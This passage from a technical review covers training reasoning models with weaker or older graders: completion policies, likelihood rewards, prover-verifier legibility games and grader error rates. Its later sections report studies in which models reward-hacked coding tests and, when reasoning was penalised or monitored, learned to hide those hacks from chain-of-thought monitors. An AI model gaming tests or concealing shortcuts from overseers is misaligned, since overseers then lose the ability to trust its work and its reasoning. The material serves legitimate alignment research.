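A *best-of-K* completion policy makes *K* attempts with the student and succeeds if any of them is correct. If the student's chance of success after a step is *q*, the best-of-K policy's chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. This increases with *q*, so the policy always ranks two steps in the same order as the student's own chances of success do. The table shows the effect on two steps from which the student succeeds 10% and 30% of the time.

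| *K* | Value after the worse step | Value after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the student itself) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The difference between the steps doubles with four attempts and nearly disappears with 32. Because the ranking never changes, a bigger difference also means a bigger E[*A*^μ*A*^π]. The recommendation to use a moderate *K* for a struggling student therefore still holds, despite the error in the proof.

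The same formula shows why a strong student might need a weaker completion policy. If the student succeeds from two steps 90% and 98% of the time, even *K* = 4 raises both rates above 99.9%, so making the policy stronger shrinks the difference between the steps. An older model that succeeds from them 30% and 60% of the time would separate them clearly. But an older model might instead reverse their order, which a best-of-*K* policy can't do, so the developer has to check.

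### The results on Gemma models

Setlur and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. They first used progress scores to guide *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of promising partial solutions, extends each one and drops the rest. This tests how informative the scores are without training the student. Beam search with progress scores was over 8% more accurate than sampling whole solutions and letting an outcome verifier choose among them. With the 2B student, best-of-4 was a better completion policy than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

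They then used the three models as completion policies for one another. The 2B and 9B students each did best with a stronger model, the 9B and 27B respectively. For the 27B student, the 9B model worked better than the 27B model. This result is often the one of interest, because a weaker model helped a much stronger student. But the experiment had no model larger than 27B, so the only alternative that wasn't weaker was the student itself, which is a poor completion policy at any strength.

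The reinforcement learning results are better evidence for using weaker completion policies. The students were 2B and 9B models, and the candidate completion policies were the same two models as they stood after the first fine-tuning. The 2B policy worked better for both students, although it was smaller than the 9B student and an earlier version of the 2B student. The scores kept helping after the students had overtaken both policies. Training on progress raised test accuracy by over 7 percentage points compared with training on outcomes alone, and it reached the outcome-trained model's accuracy about six times faster.

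Rewarding progress also kept the student's attempts more varied. Given 64 or more attempts at each problem, the 2B student was less likely to solve it at least once after outcome training than before reinforcement learning. The student trained on progress stayed more than 7 points ahead of the outcome-trained one for any number of attempts up to 128. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to good steps earning credit even in failed attempts, so the student keeps trying promising approaches until it can complete them.

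Three features of these experiments limit what they show about weak graders. Every process advantage verifier was a 9B model, including those that predicted the success of the 2B policy, so the scorer was not small even when the completion policy was. The sixfold saving is in training iterations and excludes the compute used to sample the millions of endings. Responses could also be at most 512 tokens long, whereas current reasoning models write many thousands, so there would be more places to cut and much longer endings to sample.

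### A student that never succeeds

Progress scores might seem most useful when the student can't solve a problem at all. Outcome training stalls if no sampled answer is right, which *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) still lists as a basic problem of the approach. A completion policy that sometimes succeeds could in principle show which of the student's failed attempts had started well.

Prakash and Buvanesh tested this independently in October 2025, using their own code because no official version was available. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its branches. On the hard version, with ten branches of ten nodes each, the student never succeeded. No training method they tried changed that, including *VinePPO*, which scores steps by the student's own continuations, and a method that rewards getting at least one of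 several attempts right. When the completion policy also never succeeded, every step scored zero, as the definitions imply.

Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two completion policies that could do the task. Both were trained versions of the same model, with 65% and 85% accuracy on the hard graphs, and they gave non-zero progress scores about 50% and 60% of the time. The student still failed, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the available space. The researchers believe the completion policies were too poorly aligned with the student, which fits the role of agreement in the theorem.

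Other explanations are possible. The completion policies may have been too strong, since both ran in best-of-4 form. A policy that succeeds 65% of the time would succeed more than 98% of the time with four tries, if the attempts were independent and every problem equally hard. A non-zero score may also be noise. If a policy succeeds 65% of the time both before and after a useless step, two estimates based on four sampled endings each will differ by chance in 71% of cases. If the student never succeeds, the outcome reward can't correct this noise.

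On small graphs, with three branches of three nodes, the student began with a success rate of about 20% and every method worked. Adding graphs with five branches of five nodes to the hard training set also solved the hard task with only outcome rewards. This worked only if the easier graphs required the right skill. When they had just two branches, the student learned to explore two and then commit to an answer, which didn't help on graphs with ten.

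This is consistent with the Gemma results, since those students could already solve some problems. But it suggests that a developer should try easier problems before using a completion policy. It also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of policy, and Setlur and colleagues offer no automatic method for choosing one. They suggest that training the completion policy alongside the student might work, but they didn't test this.

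### Scoring the reference answer directly

Sampling endings takes a lot of compute, but it isn't necessary once the reasoning is complete and only the answer remains. At that point, a model's chance of giving the reference answer is the probability it assigns to that answer's tokens. The developer can replace the student's answer with the reference answer and compute this probability in a single forward pass.

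*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this probability as the reward in a method called VeriFree. If *x* is the question, *z* the reasoning and *y** the reference answer, the reward is π(*y** | *x*, *z*), computed by the student itself. When only one string counts as correct, this equals the student's expected accuracy after that reasoning. An ordinary outcome reward estimates the same quantity by sampling one answer and scoring it 0 or 1. Using the probability removes the randomness of sampling an answer, and Zhou and colleagues prove that this can't make the training signal noisier. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subject areas, VeriFree raised a 1.7B Qwen3 model's score from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% when training used a separate verifier model.

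Assuming that only one string is correct is a strong assumption, since 8/5 and 1.6 are the same answer. Multiplying token probabilities also makes the reward very sensitive to wording. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-token answer with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large, although that token is still unlikely. *RLPR* uses the average instead, which rises only from 0.537 to 0.550. In its experiments, replacing the average with the product lowered the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4 to 33.5.

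RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. This resembles the progress measure from Setlur and colleagues, but treats all the reasoning as one step. Under GRPO, the subtraction by itself changes nothing, because RLPR subtracts the same amount from every response in the group. Only the zero floor has an effect. It gives the same score to all reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely.

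Even good models assign tiny probabilities to long answers. A 300-token proof whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. Its logarithm is a manageable −31.6. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two 3B models and found that only the log-probability performed well in every setting. On long proofs, the models learned nothing from the plain probability.

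Rewarding the log-probability of the reference answer worked on proofs, but one model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. Its final performance matched that of a model fine-tuned to write the proof with no reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that longer reasoning initially went with lower log-probabilities for the reference answer, so training favoured shorter reasoning. When they forced the model to keep its reasoning, performance got worse. On mathematics problems with short answers, the reasoning shortened at first and then recovered. A likelihood reward can therefore improve a model's answers without improving its reasoning, which defeats the purpose if the developer wants to train the reasoning.

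Later methods vary what the scorer reads and how the developer uses the score. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-probability of the reference answer to supplement right-or-wrong rewards, which can't distinguish between two wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) measures how likely the scorer is to produce the reference answer given the answer the student wrote, so an equivalent answer in different words can still earn a high score. Both use the student as its own scorer. *DARL* states the assumption behind such methods, that a high-capacity model's outputs are consistent enough for the model to evaluate them itself.

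### What changes with an older, frozen scorer

A developer could instead compute the probability with an older model μ that stays fixed. The only change to the formula is that μ(*y** | *x*, *z*) replaces π(*y** | *x*, *z*), but this has a larger effect on the training.

When the student scores itself, each VeriFree update makes useful reasoning more likely and also makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning. Zhou and colleagues weight the second effect by the reward, so reasoning that concludes "a total of 7 apples" does little to teach the student to answer 6. With a frozen scorer, the second effect disappears because updating the student doesn't change μ. The reward also stops measuring the student's accuracy. A student could write reasoning that leads the older model to 408, then answer 401 itself, and lose no reward. The developer therefore has to keep a separate reward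 for the student's own answer, as Setlur and colleagues do with *Q*^π in their formula.

Freezing the scorer might protect the reasoning, because the student can then raise its score only by writing more helpful text. A student that scores itself can also raise its reward by learning the reference answers directly, as the models with 9-token reasoning did. However, Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments don't test whether freezing the scorer protects the reasoning, and a frozen scorer could also give short reasoning higher scores from the start.

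An experiment in RLPR suggests that the scorer can be very small. Yu and colleagues had people label responses to 50 mathematical and 50 general questions, then measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct response above a wrong one (the AUC, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones). A verifier model trained for the purpose scored 0.92 on mathematics and 0.69 on general questions. The answer probability from Qwen2.5-0.5B, with no special training, scored higher on both. Larger scorers did better on general questions but hardly any better on mathematics.

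This is probably because a small model can give the reference answer a high probability just by copying the conclusion, which reasoning usually states before the answer field. That helps with recognising a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, but the score then mostly measures whether the conclusion is right. Response D, with its two cancelling errors, would probably score about as well as A. Measuring the probability at earlier points in the reasoning wouldn't fully replace sampled endings. After "17 × 20 = 340", a weak model may be unable to give the answer immediately but able to reach it in two more lines, and only a sampled ending would show that.

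*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) used frozen scorers to grade much stronger models. GPT-5.5 and other models read part of a recent physics or mathematics paper and predicted how a half-finished equation would end. The score was how much more likely the true ending became for the scorer, Qwen3-8B, after it read the prediction. Over 1,363 equations, GPT-5.5's average score rose with each increase in its reasoning effort, and a much larger scorer, Kimi K2.6, ranked the effort levels in the same order. An 8B model could therefore measure differences between settings of a far more capable one, at least on average. Scores on individual equations were too noisy for reliable ranking, and the difference between medium and high effort was not statistically significant with the 8B scorer.

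Part of the noise comes from differences in order, which can affect any reward of this kind. If the true ending is X + A + B and the prediction is X + B + A, the scorer assigns a high probability to B after X and a very low one to A. A nearly perfect prediction can therefore lose more on that token than a vague one would. Ranard limits this loss by raising any token log-probability below −2 to −2.

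Ranard also looked for ways to raise the score without predicting anything, such as replacing the prediction with nearby text from the paper or with material that primes the scorer. To imitate the most effective such trick, Ranard fine-tuned the scorer to do well from context alone. GPT-5.5's predictions still beat that control on unseen papers, but those of the smaller GPT-5.4 nano didn't. None of the models in this experiment had been trained against the scorer, whereas a student in reinforcement learning would have thousands of updates in which to learn tricks that the control doesn't cover.

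The scorer in this experiment read only the prediction, not GPT-5.5's reasoning. Ranard notes that rewarding the reasoning directly would steer its content and form towards whatever the scorer rates highly. A developer who wants to score the reasoning could delete its stated conclusion so that the older model can't copy it, but the score would then depend on whether the older model can follow the student's reasoning to the end.

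## Reasoning a weaker model can follow

An older model has to be able to follow the student's reasoning to judge it or continue it. Outcome training does nothing to ensure this, because it rewards private shorthand as much as a clear derivation if both reach the correct answer.

### Legible, correct and faithful

Reasoning is *legible* to a reader who can check it, which means accepting sound solutions and rejecting wrong ones, including those written to look right. Any claim of legibility has to specify the reader, because a proof that is clear to a mathematician may be useless to a model with a billion parameters. Legibility is easy to confuse with correctness and faithfulness. Here, reasoning is *correct* if its final answer is right, and *faithful* if the text reflects what produced that answer.

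Any of these can occur without the others. In the invented examples below, the reader is a small model that can do arithmetic but knows little algebra.

| Only property | What the student writes for 17 × 24 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; total 398 | The student copied 398 from a faulty answer key and made up the working afterwards. The reader can find the error. |
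| Correct | (41² − 7²) / 4 = 408 | The student had memorised 408. The reader can confirm the arithmetic, but can't tell what it has to do with 17 × 24. |
| Faithful | 20>34_ 4>58 :: 398 | The student really did work from these notes, but the reader can't decode them and the answer is wrong. |

Faithfulness is harder to test than correctness or legibility. A developer can check correctness against a reference answer and measure legibility by giving the text to the reader. But a made-up justification can look exactly like a genuine one, so a grader can't tell them apart by reading alone. The developer has to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did by cutting the reasoning short.

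Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, looked for correct answers that depended little on the reasoning before them. They estimated the continuation value at points along each response by having the model that wrote it generate 128 continuations from each point. In 20% of the correct responses they analysed from Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 2024 AIME, the chance of success stayed low until a jump near the end, which they associate with guessing. In one response, Qwen3-0.6B answered 80 after a long stretch of work that didn't lead to that answer, and stated that it was guessing. That statement made the response more faithful than a tidy but false derivation would have been, though a grader might well have scored the derivation higher.

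### Do weak models benefit from strong reasoning?

Bachmann and colleagues also gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and had them finish the problem. They tested Qwen3-0.6B on the 2025 AIME with reasoning from Qwen3-32B, which has about 50 times as many parameters, and from GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from a different developer. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy improved significantly with as little as 20% of the reasoning, and it solved problems it couldn't solve alone. Reasoning from Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same model family, helped more. They plot the accuracies as curves instead of listing them, so it is easier to see where the improvement starts than exactly how large it is.

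The same pattern appeared on the 2024 AIME, where Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B continued solutions by Qwen3-235B. Those solutions were the clean summaries that the large model writes after it has finished reasoning. By then it has already chosen an approach that works, so 20% of the summary may represent much more than 20% of the effort. With raw reasoning, the weak model may only need to copy the answer, because reasoning models often find it early and then keep checking it.

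In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested for copying in a much larger comparison. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They kept the problems that all 12 models had solved, cut the reasoning at many points, and had two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, continue from each cut. A large model's *transfer utility* is the small models' average accuracy across all the cuts. When the researchers left out every cut made after the answer had appeared, the ranking of the 12 models changed only moderately (the average correlation with the original ranking was 0.84), so copying doesn't explain most of the differences.

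A student's accuracy seems to be a poor guide to whether a weaker model can use its reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but came 11th for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy, at 70%, and came first and third for transfer utility. The models' overall ranks on the two measures have a correlation of only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from no relationship in a sample that small. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but their conclusion that the highest-performing models rank lowest is too strong.

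A model's ability to continue a piece of reasoning seems related to its ability to check it, but the two are not the same. Roytburg and colleagues found that transfer utility helped predict how well weak models could verify mathematical and logical reasoning, but was less predictive for reasoning that depended on facts. This makes sense, since a clear layout can't help a model check a fact it doesn't know.

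A developer also can't judge by eye which steps a weak model needs. One AIME problem gives two walking speeds and asks how long a walk takes at a third. Bachmann and colleagues found that when a small Qwen2.5 model set up the equations and solved for the speed, which most people would consider the hard part, its chance of success barely rose. It rose mostly when the model substituted the speed back in to find the time, because it usually went wrong at that step.

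### Training a model to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained for legibility directly. They had previously rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model began solving each problem several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than those the model wrote before this training.

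Their remedy is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. The verifier in the main experiment had a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. As the *helpful prover* it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and as the *sneaky prover* it should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Each round goes as follows:

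1. Collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. Train a verifier to score the correct solutions above the wrong ones, using reference answers to tell which are which.
3. Freeze the verifier and train the prover against it with reinforcement learning, choosing one of the two roles at random each time.
4. Add the new prover's solutions to the collection, reset both models to their initial weights, and start the next round.

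The prover's reward for a solution depends on how far the verifier's score is above or below the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The table shows invented examples.

| Verifier's score relative to average | Final answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | correct | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| +0.3 | wrong | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| −0.5 | correct | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | wrong | −1 | −1 |

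A helpful prover therefore loses more for a correct solution that the verifier rates as slightly unconvincing than for a wrong solution that the verifier rates as slightly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because a version that put correctness first trained worse. They suspect the two roles quickly developed different styles in that version, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style without learning to find errors.

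The sneaky prover is meant to give the verifier errors that are harder to catch. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones were mostly sound, with a single flaw such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem. The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training separate sneaky provers to attack verifiers, for up to 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack after the initial round, while those with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fourth.

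The human contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were much more often correct than the original model's and just as legible to the contractors. The game therefore preserved the legibility that ordinary training reduces, but didn't improve it. The contractors also caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, though that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Legibility to a small model carried over to people, which is encouraging, but the only subject tested was grade-school mathematics.

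The method worked similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When it had equal compute, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, though they hadn't tuned the settings for every size. Last year's model could easily have between a sixtieth of the new model's compute and the same amount, and results differed greatly between those two points.

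A developer who grades with a frozen copy of last year's model is using a different method. The verifier here learns from new errors every round, and it needs reference answers to do so.

### The legibility tax and the translator

Training the prover to be legible made it much less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover in Kirchner and colleagues' game reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. This loss is called the *legibility tax*. Kirchner and colleagues thought their experiment might exaggerate it, because the prover had to use one text both to work out the answer and to explain it. A person would normally do the rough work first and then write up a clean version.

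Kim and Lee train a *solver* for correctness alone and freeze it. A second model, the *translator*, then rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers. It sees the reference answer so that it knows which answer to avoid. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

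Their theorem concerns an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a rule first, the translators respond as well as they can, and nobody can do better by changing. Kim and Lee prove that the models are in such an equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- The translator always gives the same answer as the solver.
- The verifier accepts every translation whose answer is correct.
- The verifier rejects every possible text whose answer is wrong.

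Kim and Lee call the condition on the translator "faithfulness", but it only requires the answers to match, so a translation can meet it without reflecting how the solver found the answer.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could follow the translation. The verifier can be any function, including one that stores every answer and checks only the last line. The translator could then write "408" with no reasoning and satisfy all three conditions. In practice, the verifier's weakness has to prevent this, since a small model that can't solve the problem needs an argument it can check. But the theorem doesn't assume a weak verifier, and if the verifier is too weak, the perfect equilibrium the theorem describes may not be reachable.

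Kim and Lee tested the method on grade-school mathematics, with Llama-2-7B as both solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Translator, rewriting the solver's solutions | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was bound to be close to the solver's. There is less evidence on the more important question of whether the translations were easier to check. They became shorter and more structured, and the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. The comparison with the ordinary game is also limited, because that game's prover had to write its proof without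 reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low accuracy. The experiment shows that a developer can add a translator without losing accuracy, but not how much the translator improves legibility.

When the solver is wrong, the reward also penalises unpersuasive translations more than persuasive ones. Kim and Lee reverse the sign of the verifier's score, which should discourage the translator from defending a wrong answer persuasively, but they give any translation with a below-average score a flat −2. Each group has only four translations, so none can score more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and even the most persuasive defence of a wrong answer loses only about 1.7. Changing the size of the flat penalty might fix this.

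### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

An advantage of using a translator is that it leaves the solver's own reasoning alone. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or *reward hack*, earns the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

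The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the penalty was working.

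The 61% is the fall in the use of this vocabulary, not in the number of openly discussed hacks. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the silent ones would have increased from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On that assumption, most of the change in vocabulary came from the model using fewer such words when it did discuss a hack.

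This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. The best evidence about the cause comes from a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that penalising the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking.

Suppose that a coding task gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests, and that a grader subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt that succeeds 40% of the time gets 0.4 on average, an openly discussed shortcut gets 0.5, and a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention gets 1. Training therefore favours hiding the shortcut, although the developer never meant to reward concealment. Doubling the penalty makes the openly discussed shortcut worse than the honest attempt, but the hidden one still gets 1.

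### Which kinds of grading create this pressure

The student has an incentive to hide something whenever admitting it in the reasoning lowers the score. Grading the reasoning creates this incentive even if the grader's instructions don't mention shortcuts. For example, a grader asked to mark the quality of the reasoning would probably take marks off for "I'll guess 80", and the student could avoid the loss by inventing a derivation. The original prover–verifier game has the same problem, because the verifier scores the same text in which the prover works out its answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggested a translator partly because they worried that optimising the reasoning could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

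Grading only the answer doesn't directly penalise admissions in the reasoning, and the run with the reasoning hidden suggests that this helps. The protection is incomplete, though, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, and a habit that training instils in one could spread to the other. Leaving the reasoning ungraded also doesn't keep it legible. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only for correctness, it produced unintelligible solutions.

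A completion policy continues the student's reasoning without judging it, so it doesn't penalize the student for admitting a shortcut. Suppose the student writes that the tests cover only three inputs, so it will return those three answers directly. An older model that continues from there can use the same shortcut and pass the same tests, so mentioning it raises the continuation value. This grading gives the student no obvious reason to hide a shortcut, but it could reinforce the shortcut. Setlur and colleagues didn't test either effect.

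Continuation scores can still make reasoning less faithful. They reward text that helps the older model, which may include explanations the student doesn't need or use. A student could learn to write a good tutorial while reaching its own answer another way. Scoring the probability of the reference answer carries a similar risk.

The developer can also have the older model read the reasoning without using its findings in the reward. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking in coding tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents under light optimisation, but with heavier optimisation the agents learned to keep hacking without revealing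 it in their reasoning.

Keeping a monitor out of the reward takes care. If the developer deletes every attempt the monitor flags, the student still learns from the hacks the monitor missed, which tend to be the silent ones. Repairing the tests the student exploited removes the reward for both open and silent hacks.

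## How much grading error reinforcement learning can absorb

When the reward is an older model's verdict, no reference answer catches the model's mistakes. Two rates describe those mistakes, and a developer can estimate both by testing the grader on answers with known labels:

- The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts.
- The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

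The difference, *J* = TPR − FPR, is the grader's *discrimination*, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often.

### Why the sign of J decides the direction

Suppose the errors are random, so the grader accepts any correct answer with probability TPR and any wrong one with probability FPR, whatever else the answer contains. If the student is wrong with probability *p*, the average reward is (1 − *p*)TPR + *p*FPR. GRPO subtracts this average from every reward, which on average leaves

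- *pJ* for a correct answer, and
- −(1 − *p*)*J* for a wrong one.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these numbers but not their signs. Training therefore favours correct answers if *J* is positive and wrong answers if it is negative.

Take a group of eight answers, two of them correct, and a grader with a TPR of 0.8.

| FPR | *J* | Correct answers accepted (of 2) | Wrong answers accepted (of 6) | Average reward | Correct answer's reward minus average | Wrong answer's reward minus average |
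|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.425 | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 0.875 | −0.075 | +0.025 |

If a grader accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones (an FPR of 0.3), correct answers earn 0.5 more reward on average. Training then favors correct answers, even when more than half of the accepted answers are wrong. If the grader also accepts 80% of wrong answers, the difference is zero and its rewards give training no useful signal.

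Accuracy can be misleading here. A grader that rejected all eight answers would be right about six of them, slightly more than the useful grader in the first row, which averages 5.8, but its *J* would be zero. These figures are also averages over many groups. The useful grader accepts at least one wrong answer in 88% of groups.

### Rate or fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this argument to a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the student gives either a good or a bad answer to a question, and the probability *p* of a bad one changes as

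d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J*/σ(*p*)) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. The last factor makes learning slow when the student is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because there is little to compare.

Everything else on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the outcome. If *J* is positive, the bad answers eventually disappear. If it is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, the bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that while *J* stays positive, noise affects how fast the student learns but not where it ends up.

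Grading errors can slow training considerably. Late in training, the model's error rate falls with training time *t* in proportion to 1/*t*² if the grader never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to 1/*t* if it sometimes does. Cutting the error rate tenfold then requires ten times as much total training time, instead of about three times.

The conclusion about fate also assumes there is no penalty keeping the student close to its reference copy. With the penalty, the student stops where the pull back towards the reference balances the push from the reward, and a lower *J* means a weaker push. Suppose the student starts out wrong 75% of the time and the reward term in the equation has ten times the weight of the penalty. It would end up wrong about 11% of the time with a perfect grader but about 27% with the grader in the first row of the table, and more training wouldn't close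 that gap.

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B without the penalty on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program, then flipped some verdicts at random to set the TPR and FPR. They did five runs of 1,410 steps at each setting. The student solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| *J* | TPR | FPR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
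| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at a *J* of zero matches the prediction. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy students would eventually have caught up, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge. The last row is worse than the equation predicts, since a *J* of −0.1 should move the student more slowly than a *J* of 0.3. One possible reason is that failing students wrote answers longer than the limit, which automatically earned zero and would have lowered *J* further.

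### False positives and false negatives at the same J

The two graders with a *J* of 0.3 make opposite kinds of error. The strict one never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 70% of correct ones, and the lenient one accepts every correct answer along with 70% of wrong ones. The strict grader trained the better student. Rad and colleagues connect this result to the late-training rates, but those rates favour the lenient grader because it has no false negatives.

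The σ(*p*) in their equation, the standard deviation of a grader's rewards, explains it better. At the start, when the student is wrong 87% of the time, the strict grader accepts about 4% of answers, all of them correct. The lenient grader accepts about 74%, and 83% of those are wrong. The standard deviation is 0.19 for the strict grader and 0.44 for the lenient one. GRPO divides by this number, so the strict grader's push towards correct answers is about 2.3 times as strong.

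In practice the advantage is smaller, because the equation leaves out group size. With eight attempts per question, the strict grader would reject all eight in 73% of groups, and those groups contribute nothing to training. Allowing for this reduces the ratio from 2.3 to about 1.25.

Once the student is right more than half the time, wrongly rejecting correct answers adds more noise than wrongly accepting incorrect ones, because there are more correct answers to misgrade. Avoiding false positives above all is therefore sound advice for hard problems, but random errors alone don't justify it for easy ones.

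### When the errors aren't random

All of this assumes that the grader's errors are unrelated to what the student writes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. They distinguish random errors, systematic errors that the student can't trigger, and errors that the student can find and trigger repeatedly.

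A student model can still learn well when many of its grades are randomly wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems, making 16 attempts at each problem and sometimes reversing every test result for the whole group of attempts. Without reversals, the model scored 89.0%. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. At 40%, the best score in each run was about 8 points lower on average.

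Reversing a whole group's results flips the sign of every advantage, so if this happens 30% of the time, the average advantage still has the right sign and 40% of its original size. Reversing the results of individual attempts scrambles the ranking within a group, and doing this to only 10% of attempts lowered performance by nearly 4 points. Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, even though *J* would still be 0.4.

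An error that recurs every time a question comes up is more harmful than a random one, because it doesn't average out. A grader that always treats 401 as the answer to 17 × 24 has a negative *J* on that question, even if its average *J* is high. But it doesn't reward the student for answering 401 to other questions.

Zhu and Kang produced errors of this kind by replacing reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across five mathematics benchmarks when 10% of the reference answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A method that corrects the reward for known error rates didn't help, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true rates. The method assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, but these errors depended on the question.

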